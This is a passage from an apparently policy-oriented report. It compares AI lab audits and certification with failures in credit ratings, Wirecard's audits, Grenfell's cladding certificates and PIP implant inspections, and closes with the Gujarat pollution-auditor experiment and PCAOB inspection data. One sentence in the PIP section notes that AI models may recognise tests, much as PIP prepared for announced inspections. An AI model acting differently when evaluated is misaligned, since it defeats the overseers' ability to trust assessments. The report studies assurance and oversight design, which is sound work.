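Some people did look at the mortgages. Investment banks hired specialist firms to review loans before buying them, and one of the largest was Clayton Holdings. Between January 2006 and June 2007, HuffPost reported, Clayton examined 911,039 mortgages. Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) gives the number that failed as 255,802, or 28%. The banks accepted 39% of the failures anyway, so about one in nine of all the loans Clayton reviewed went through despite a failing grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published the results by bank, including these:

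| Bank | Loans Clayton rejected | Share of rejected loans the bank accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% |

A loan could fail Clayton's review without being a bad loan. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, explained in *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010) that some loans failed because the file had no property appraisal, and others because the credit score was 640 when the guidelines required 650. A loan could also pass even if the borrower was unlikely to repay, because Clayton compared each loan mainly with the lender's own guidelines, much as an Illinois auditor will compare a lab's conduct with the lab's own safety framework. A lender could have gotten more loans through by loosening its guidelines. Clayton also did not confirm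 that the documents in the files were authentic.

The reviews removed few weak loans because they covered only a small part of each pool. Banks generally chose 10% to 20% of a pool for review, and HuffPost reported samples as low as 5% at the height of the boom. If a bank randomly sampled 100 loans from a pool of 1,000 and got Clayton's average results, 28 of the sampled loans would fail to meet the guidelines, and the bank would accept 11 of them and remove 17. About 252 of the other 900 loans would also have failed. Of the 983 loans left in the pool, 263, or about 27%, would fall short of the guidelines, compared with 28% before the review. If the bank had sampled the most suspicious loans instead, the other 900 would have been somewhat better.

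Some lenders put loans that buyers had rejected into their next pool. Fremont Investment & Loan kept offering a loan until buyers had rejected it three times. If reviewers checked a random 10% of each pool and caught every bad loan they checked, a bad loan would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being rejected three times in a row.

The sample was much more useful as a warning about the whole pool, and the banks used it that way when they negotiated prices. Beal testified that Clayton's reports went to the bank and the seller. As far as Clayton knew, nobody gave them to investors or the rating agencies as part of turning the loans into bonds. The prospectuses typically disclosed that a "substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines, but not how small the sample was or how many of its loans had failed.

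Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the Commission that he had offered such data to the agencies. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that he named S&P, Fitch and Moody's. He said they thought the data were great but did not want them, and he inferred that this was because lower ratings would have lost them business. Johnson was promoting a new Clayton product at the time, but the finding that the agencies did not check the loans doesn't depend on his account.

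Mortgage buyers who expected to bear the losses had more of the loans checked. Coffee quotes the president of a rival review firm as saying that buyers who kept mortgages as an investment had 50% to 100% of them examined. For loans that banks planned to repackage and sell, the usual sample fell from 25–40% early in the decade to 10% in 2006.

### Insurers with a rating to lend

Bond insurers appeared to add another layer of safety by promising to make a bond's payments if the issuer couldn't. The bond then took on the insurer's rating, so an insurer rated AAA could raise a weaker bond to AAA without any change in the loans behind it. In *Bond Insurers*, a report for Congress, Webel and Getter (2008) counted twelve companies that insured about $2.3 trillion of bonds and collected $3.2 billion in premiums in 2006, or roughly $720 of bonds for each dollar of annual premiums.

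The insurers had started with municipal bonds, which rarely default, and moved into mortgage-backed and similar securities in the 1990s. In early 2008, according to Webel and Getter, optimists argued that the insurers were unlikely to have covered the riskiest mortgage bonds because they insured only highly rated ones. But people had begun to doubt those ratings. An investor who trusted the bonds because a AAA company insured them, and trusted the company because the bonds it insured had high ratings, was reasoning in a circle.

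The insurers had real support from outside that circle in their capital and municipal business, but not enough to preserve their ratings. On 5 June 2008, S&P cut MBIA and Ambac from AAA to AA (InvestmentNews, *MBIA and Ambac downgraded by S&P*, 2008). Two weeks later Moody's went further, lowering Ambac by three grades and MBIA by five (*Moody's slashes Ambac, MBIA ratings*). By July 2009, both agencies rated Ambac close to default, according to ratings listed by The Bond Buyer. Towns with no connection to subprime lending also suffered, because about half of all outstanding municipal bonds were insured and could lose their high ratings when the insurer did.

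The downgrades of the mortgage securities themselves were far larger. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, counts more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA-rated securities over the crisis. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that Moody's and S&P eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk (below investment grade). By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion on such CDOs.

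### Was the law or the payment at fault?

In 1999 the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the rules were to blame because they let rating agencies sell "regulatory licenses". A high rating lets a regulated investor buy a bond, or hold less capital against it, and an issuer will pay for that even if the rating contains no useful information about risk. An agency can therefore stay in business after its ratings stop being accurate. On this view, the remedy is to take ratings out of the law.

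The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues that the legal value of ratings also led to the issuer-pays model, since it gave agencies something to sell to issuers. The dates fit this only loosely, because the agencies switched more than thirty years after the 1936 rule and shortly before the SEC began to recognise them.

John Coffee, also a law professor, agrees that investors relied too much on ratings but thinks issuer pays was the main cause. He points to a change in the agencies' clients after 2000. When the agencies mostly rated company bonds, no client supplied more than 1% of their business, but in 2007 six banks controlled over half the market in mortgage securities, and any of them could threaten to take a stream of deals elsewhere. A former Moody's manager testified that people there understood that a manager could lose the job over even a small loss of market share. Coffee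 also cites a study in which Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that securities from large issuers lost significantly more value in the crash than those from small issuers, in both AAA and lower grades.

Competition among rating agencies seems to have made matters worse. Fitch's share of US ratings rose from 20% in 2000 to 45% in 2006, and Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings became more generous as its share grew. Issuers may also have shopped for favourable ratings. According to a summary by Ichimura (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and that their downgrades were more severe. An issuer that asked several agencies and used only the most favourable rating would end up with a single rating, though Benmelech and Dlugosz call their evidence suggestive.

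Neither cause can be sufficient on its own. Regulators also relied on company bond ratings for decades, and issuers paid for them, yet Coffee writes that the failure was largely limited to structured products such as mortgage bonds and CDOs. Defenders of the agencies can also point out that, over the long run, higher-rated companies have defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. Defaults are public, so this record can be checked without trusting the agencies. However, the recognised agencies downgraded the energy company Enron only four days before it went bankrupt, and the inflation that Becker and Milbourn found was in company ratings.

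Coffee's point about large clients explains the difference between the two markets better than the legal rules do. An agency that inflated a manufacturer's rating would risk its reputation for a single fee, while one that inflated a large bank's ratings could expect dozens more deals. But one of Coffee's sources also supports Partnoy. From 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers, which suggests that they had begun to distrust the ratings, yet they still bought the securities. Some may have wanted the higher yield, as Coffee argues, but regulated investors also needed the rating to be allowed to buy.

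Coffee notes that investors, too, often prefer generous ratings and dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. This complicates any plan to make investors pay for ratings again, because the pressure they put on agencies would be different but perhaps not much weaker.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress tried both remedies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required federal regulators to replace the references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies* praises this change but objects that the Act kept the SEC's system of recognising agencies. Other provisions directed the SEC to find an alternative to the issuer-pays model for structured products.

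Later assessments of the reforms are mostly negative. In *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (2013), Manns thought that removing the legal references to ratings had made only a marginal difference, and that the most important question, who should choose and pay the agency, was unresolved. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy argued that the reforms had failed and that the agencies were still very influential. Bradshaw (2021) likewise concluded that the agencies held a "quasi-governmental position" in the economy. These are legal scholars' judgments about the agencies' power, and they don't establish whether ratings became more accurate.

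Congress removed ratings from federal rules, but this had little effect, partly because private contracts still required them. In a 2004 survey cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 87% of responding organisations with outstanding debt had been required to maintain a specified rating. Many pension funds and university endowments also lacked the staff and loan data to replace the agencies' work. If the EU repealed its presumption of conformity, hospitals would probably keep asking AI suppliers for certificates for the same reason.

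American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* defends the agencies' record since the Dodd-Frank Act. A new SEC office examines them on site, checks how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they follow their own methods, and reports the results every year. This oversight mostly concerns compliance. A 2006 law that Dodd-Frank left in place bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so an agency could pass the examination by applying a poor model consistently.

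### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI assurance most closely resembles credit ratings where the law gives a certificate its value. Some biometric systems can't be sold in the EU without a certificate, so a provider needs one even if no customer believes it, just as a bank wanted a AAA rating because it reduced the capital the bank had to hold. The White House's vague requirement for an independent auditor also resembles the SEC's reliance on "nationally recognized" rating agencies, a term the SEC left undefined.

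Assessors' track records are much harder to measure in AI than in credit rating. Bonds either pay or default, so the public eventually learns whether an agency's ratings were any good. Even so, Manns reports that officials struggled to find a fair benchmark, partly because agencies might shape their methods to do well on it. A good record can also come just before a failure. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes figures showing that only 0.04% of S&P's AAA mortgage securities had ever defaulted by 15 September 2007, two months after the mass downgrades began.

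Severe AI harms may never be common enough to show how good a certifier is. A certifier might have 20 approved models in use at any time, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if the certifier is strict, or 1 in 1,000 if it is lax. Over ten years, a strict certifier would have a 99.8% chance of a clean record, and a lax one would have an 82% chance. A clean decade is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with a strict certifier as with a lax one. A lax certifier's first disaster would come after fifty years, on average. Customers could judge a certifier much sooner on common harms, such as leaked records, but one that is good at preventing leaks may know very little about weapons.

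AI assessors have one advantage over the rating agencies, which could not observe in 2006 whether a family would still be paying its mortgage in 2009. If the lab provides access, an evaluator can put a dangerous request to a model thousands of times before release and see what it does. The agencies' more basic failure was accepting the seller's data without looking at a sample of loans. AI assessors can therefore avoid that failure more easily, at least for dangers that show up in tests.

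However, pressure from large clients may be worse for AI auditors than it was for rating agencies. Lehman Brothers, the biggest underwriter of mortgage securities in 2007, handled 10.8% of that market. Only a few companies are large enough to be covered by the Illinois audit law, and an auditor with four of them as clients would depend on each for about a quarter of its income from these audits.

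## How have auditors and certifiers approved what nobody had checked?

The rating agencies didn't check the sellers' loan data, though the loans were real. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for almost a decade before about €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. A British certifier approved cladding panels without seeing the results of their worst fire test, and the panels later burned on Grenfell Tower in London. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland kept approving the French breast-implant maker PIP while the company used industrial silicone.

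| | Wirecard | Grenfell Tower | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relied on whom | Investors on EY, and EY on a trustee | Contractors and building-control officers on a certifier, and the certifier on the manufacturer | Surgeons and patients on TÜV Rheinland, and TÜV Rheinland on PIP's files |
| Document passed along | The trustee's letters confirming the balance | A product certificate | A certificate for PIP's quality system and design |
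| Check left undone | Asking the bank | Testing the panels in the form used on the tower | Testing an implant, or comparing gel purchases with output |
| Observation that ended it | Two banks denied having the money | The fire | Inspectors found the wrong silicone at the factory |

### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard processed card payments for shops. It said that in parts of Asia, partner firms processed the payments for customers it had introduced, and owed it a share of the fees. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

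KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains that most of the money Wirecard's partners supposedly paid from 2016 to 2018, about €1 billion, went to accounts run by a trustee rather than to Wirecard, as security against losses such as refunds to shoppers. Only €85 million, about 8% of the total, went to accounts for which KPMG saw bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

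Each quarter the trustee sent a letter stating the total balance, without listing any payments. Wirecard's accountants then entered a single sum that brought the books up to the new figure. KPMG later compared the books with the letters and found no discrepancies. Since the accountants had copied the balances from the letters, the two would have matched whether or not the money existed.

The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the same trustee and from Wirecard itself.

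EY's auditors had a warning in 2016, when a statement by the trustee left Wirecard's managers scrambling for an explanation. The auditors resolved their doubt about the trustee by asking him, and he told them that he did hold the cash, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023).

EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports that one of the firm's auditors also testified that this reliance followed auditing rules. Martin Wambach, who investigated the audits for the German parliament, found that EY seemed to have validated Wirecard's Asian revenue "only indirectly", through letters from the partners and the trustee. He thought EY should have examined the payment systems of two of the partners. EY replied that criminals had deceived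 it and that its staff had worked professionally and in good faith.

### KPMG's special audit

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate allegations published in the Financial Times. KPMG wanted to trace payments to their origin, which is more than an ordinary audit requires. It asked for the bank statements behind the trustee's letters, but the trustee had just ended his contract with Wirecard and had stopped responding. A new trustee, a law firm, had supposedly moved the money to two banks in the Philippines.

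KPMG then received electronic copies of bank statements that showed large balances but didn't mention Wirecard. An employee at a branch of one bank said orally that the money was held there for Wirecard. Scanned letters from both banks, addressed to EY, named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted replies from the departments at each bank that normally answer auditors, but the pandemic delayed them. It therefore declined to judge whether the letters were reliable, and reported in April 2020 that it couldn't say whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed.

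In one KPMG test, the volumes in more than 200 million transaction records that Wirecard supplied for December 2019 matched its partners' statements to within 0.017%. KPMG called the result interim and planned to ask merchants to confirm a sample of the transactions. In September 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the presiding judge in the criminal trial said that the court had found no sign that the partner business was real. The match had shown only that two sets of figures agreed. An auditor who recalculates an AI lab's score from transcripts the lab supplied has the same problem, because the calculation can be correct even if the transcripts are incomplete or false.

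Some of the documents the auditors received were forgeries. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that the forgeries concerned a €50 million payment KPMG had asked about, and went to both KPMG and EY. The accountant denied taking part in the wider fraud.

Wirecard made KPMG's findings sound much better than they were. Less than a week after KPMG's report, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) stated that the existence and amount of the revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had written that its work was not an audit and gave no assurance about the accounts. Anyone who read only Wirecard's summary would have taken KPMG's failure to find evidence as a second favourable opinion.

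EY ended the fraud by going to the banks while auditing Wirecard's 2019 accounts. It had letters declaring that the bank accounts were real, but when it interviewed the banks' top managers, they admitted that the letters were "spurious". Wirecard disclosed the problem on 18 June 2020, and Fortune (2020) reported the banks' denials the next day. Both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a client, and the Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system (Chanjaroen, 2020). ESMA's *Fast track peer review report* records that Wirecard announced on 22 June that the €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency that week.

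Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 over its Wirecard audits and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Investors have found it harder to hold the firm responsible. *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court kept claims against EY out of the investors' joint case, which covers only false information given to the market. The lower court had reasoned that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts and EY's approval of them. Investors can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor. The criminal verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive and two other defendants is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

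### The certificate for Grenfell Tower's cladding

Seventy-two people died after fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold these panels either flat, for riveting to a wall, or folded into a shape called a cassette, which was the type used on the tower.

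In 2004, Arconic tested its cladding panels in riveted and cassette form. The riveted panels earned class B on the European fire scale, but the cassettes failed badly. Two years later the company approached the British Board of Agrément (BBA), Britain's most trusted certifier of construction products, for a certificate that would help it win residential projects. The certificate stated that the panels "may be regarded" as having a Class 0 surface, a British grade for limiting the spread of flame. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the BBA based this on the riveted panels' class B result and a test of a different, more fire-retardant product.

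Arconic never told the BBA about the cassettes, although its contract required it to hand over all its test data. The president of the Arconic subsidiary that made the panels later accepted that this was a "misleading half truth". The certificate was therefore based on two real tests, but neither was of the product used on the tower. The BBA could have protected itself by asking for a test of each form it was certifying.

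Other people then used the certificate as a reason not to investigate. According to Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, people working on the refurbishment received it, and contractors and building-control officers testified that they had trusted products because of their BBA certificates. The project's fire engineers wrote in a draft strategy that the work would not worsen external fire spread and that a later version would confirm this with an analysis, but they never produced that version. The architects, the contractors and the council's building-control officers could all have asked for it, but each could assume someone else was dealing with the matter.

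An outside laboratory directly observed the fire test of the insulation behind the panels, but anyone who relied on its report got a false description of what had been tested. In 2014 the insulation's main supplier, Celotex, had a wall containing its product tested at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a leading British fire laboratory. The wall also contained fire-resistant boards, placed where they would ensure a pass, and the test report did not mention them. Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* notes the Inquiry's finding that Celotex did this with the BRE's complicity. AI evaluators can prevent a similar misunderstanding, accidental or deliberate, by recording exactly which model and safeguards they tested.

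The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined the accreditor UKAS and certificates from the BBA and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building-control departments. A summary by the law firm Beale & Co reports that both certifiers failed to ensure that their certificates were accurate and based on test evidence, and that UKAS failed to monitor them adequately. The Inquiry thought UKAS had relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. An assessor who opened the file on the Arconic panels could have seen that part of the fire rating came from another product.

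Manufacturers bore much of the blame. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* quotes the inquiry report as calling their dishonesty "one very significant reason" that the tower had combustible cladding. Kingspan points out that it supplied only about 5% of the insulation, without knowing about the project, and that the Inquiry's first report identified the cladding panels as the principal reason the fire spread so fast.

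The government already had evidence that such panels were dangerous. In a large test it commissioned in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but officials kept the results confidential. As with the loans that Clayton rejected, the people who most needed the findings didn't receive them.

### Eight visits to an implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in dozens of countries. EU law required approval from a notified body, and TÜV Rheinland gave it after reviewing the company's quality system and a file describing the implant's design. The file listed an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

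Between November 1998 and November 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times, always with notice. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that the company had hidden the unapproved gel from the inspectors. Eight clean visits were hardly better evidence than one, because PIP could prepare for each of them. Evaluators face a similar difficulty with AI models that recognise tests.

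French health inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, and found silicone that didn't match the approved file.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008, sued the notified body TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it could maintain its approval. That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because it found that there had been no such evidence before 2010.

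Some French courts took a stricter view of the same certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found it negligent. Claimants had argued that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. If so, an inspector could have exposed the fraud by comparing PIP's gel invoices with its production figures.

The European ruling gives certifiers little reason to look for trouble. They must investigate only once they have evidence of a problem, and a certifier that reads only the files prepared for it is unlikely to find any. EU legislators later changed the medical device rules to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of products. The AI Act is closer to the old approach. After certifying an AI system, a notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality system,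 but further tests of the AI system itself are optional.

### Delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. This is partly sensible, because they know the aircraft better than officials do. On the 737 MAX, however, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and made it much more powerful during development. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and could not assess it independently.

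Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX under agreements meant to avoid duplicate work, so dozens of countries' approvals depended on the FAA's. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Europe's regulator then reviewed the design and made its own test flights before letting the aircraft return to service in January 2021. Its earlier reliance on the FAA would have been safer if someone had been responsible for telling the European regulator about important design changes.

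### What auditors' rules say about other people's evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules on how far they may rely on others. The US rules, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), didn't apply to Wirecard's German audit, but the international standards are similar in most respects. Both help identify where the audit failed.

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Evidence from independent outsiders also ranks above evidence from the company, and original documents rank above copies. By this ranking, Wirecard's screenshots were among the weakest evidence EY could have used. The trustee's letters were better because he was nominally an outsider, but a reply from the bank would have been better still.

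Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI, which partly correspond to the accountants' ranking. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, a protection Wirecard's investors lacked. They acknowledge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and no law requires auditors of AI labs to use the scale. Illinois will require these auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might make the accountants' ranking apply to them.

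A second standard, AS 2310, covers confirmation, in which an auditor asks an outside party to verify something in the accounts. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor must ask for confirmation or directly access an outsider's records. The auditor must also choose whom to ask, send the request and receive the reply without the company in between.

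The Italian food company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, showed why this control matters. According to Fortune (2020), Parmalat told its auditors to send account confirmation requests to an address that actually belonged to one of its lawyers.

To confirm Wirecard's cash, EY relied on a reply from a trustee, who said that the money was in a bank. Only the bank could confirm this from its own records. Under AS 2310, auditors should also consider whether the person replying is reliable. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed the reliability of either trustee, and EY would have had good reason to ask about this after the trouble in 2016. A stricter rule on confirmation wouldn't have been enough alone, because in 2020 EY received false letters that appeared to come from banks. EY also had to make sure that the people answering were entitled to speak for the bank.

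AI assurance has no equivalent rule, and one would be difficult to write. An auditor can ask a cloud company how much computing power a lab used, or ask an outside evaluator what it found. But no third party has a record of how dangerous a model is in the way a bank has a record of a balance, so the closest equivalent to writing to the bank is testing the model. Even then, an evaluator using the lab's interface relies on the lab to provide access to the right model, much as Parmalat's auditors relied on the company for an address.

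The audit profession also has rules about using other auditors' work. Under the PCAOB's rules, a lead auditor can either supervise another firm's work on part of a company and take responsibility for it, or divide responsibility with that firm under AS 1206. If they divide responsibility, the audit report must disclose this and how much of the company the other firm audited. The international standard, ISA 600, makes the group auditor responsible for the whole opinion and generally doesn't allow the report to mention other firms unless the law requires it.

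Disclosing another firm's work shows readers where the lead auditor's own work stopped, while taking sole responsibility for it gives the lead auditor a reason to check it. If the lead auditor could use that work without disclosing it or taking responsibility for it, readers would not know who had done it, and the lead auditor would have no such reason to check it.

KPMG found that EY had fully included the Dubai and Irish subsidiaries, which recorded much of the partner business, in its audit of the group. EY was therefore responsible for those figures. But its report gave investors no hint that the figures depended on a trustee's letters. The American rule wouldn't have revealed this either, because it covers only other auditors and not the trustee, whose word mattered more than any accountant's.

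Auditors of AI labs do not have to make this choice between responsibility and disclosure. If an auditor's report quotes SecureBio's tests of a model's refusals, the auditor does not have to state whether it checked those tests and stands behind them or is only passing them on. The Illinois law comes closest to requiring this, since auditors will have to describe the information they reviewed. SOC 2 reports are also clearer, because a company that leaves out a supplier's controls has to name the supplier.

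### The audits that nobody writes about

These cases show how an approval can fail, but not how often. Suppose auditors examine 10,000 companies in a year, 100 of which are committing serious fraud. The auditors catch 60 of the frauds and miss 40, and 10 of those 40 companies later collapse. A historian studying the collapses would find a failed audit in every one. The same would be true if the auditors had caught only 20 frauds, though there might then be 20 collapses to study. To tell good auditors from bad ones, the historian would also need to know about the frauds they caught, many of which never made the news.

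For the same reason, we can't tell from these cases how dangerous any particular shortcut is. Many auditors have probably accepted a trustee's letter about money that was really there. The stronger objection to EY's method, which doesn't depend on how many trustees lie, is that the letter would have looked the same whether or not the money was there.

Deception is also overrepresented in these cases. Wirecard, Arconic, Celotex and PIP all hid something from their assessors, whereas an AI lab whose test has a faulty answer key may be honest. But the checks that nobody made would also have caught honest mistakes. For example, a bank would have reported a missing balance whether the cause was theft or a clerical error.

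Evidence from ordinary audits is more encouraging. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang compared Chinese companies' earnings before and after auditors' corrections. The corrected figures better predicted the companies' later earnings and cash flows, so on average the auditors were finding real errors. This comparison avoids the selection problem because it includes audits that ended without a scandal.

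Auditors are not very good at finding fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and credited auditors with exposing about one in ten, fewer than either employees or journalists. This count may understate what auditors do, because it leaves out companies that corrected their draft accounts when an auditor objected and companies that stayed honest because they expected an audit.

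Selection can also make auditing look better than it is. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 led to unusually close scrutiny of its former clients. In later work, the same three researchers used that scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally comes to light, and concluded that only about a third does. Some audits that have caused no complaint must therefore be failures that nobody has noticed. The most direct way to find them is to reopen such audits and recheck the evidence, as audit regulators do when they inspect firms.

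## Does checking the auditors work?

Inspectors who recheck old audits learn how often auditors fail, but not whether inspection makes auditors more careful. The best direct evidence on whether it does comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories, then had engineers measure the pollution again.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so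 some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly kept 240 plants in the old system and moved 233 to a new one. There, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

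Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

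False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the new system, making up roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a unit based on how widely readings normally vary). J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also affected by a few very dirty plants in the old system, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

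The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings many times over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest auditor.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor could invent readings and keep the fee.

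Auditors also need to face consequences when repeat measurements expose false readings. If engineers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who gains $100 from a false reading has a financial reason to be honest only if getting caught costs more than $500.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump in the old system. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, unless something else changed at the same time. There are also tentative signs that auditors at plants in the old system were more accurate when engineers had recently repeated some of their readings.

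Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a say in who audits whom. The new guidelines also required auditors' work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) copied less of the package in its national rules. The rules call for random assignment, but another provision refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. They leave fees to later guidelines and require a new agency to monitor auditors' performance, but not to repeat any measurements. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half of the posts were vacant at the state pollution boards, which would have to act on the audits. The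 Gujarat results are therefore only weak evidence that the national scheme will work.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

The PCAOB, which sets the US rules on audit evidence, also inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

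| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four (the "Big Four") combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The audit deficiency rate across firms of all sizes fell from nearly half in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement in 2025 at a broad range of firms.

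A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

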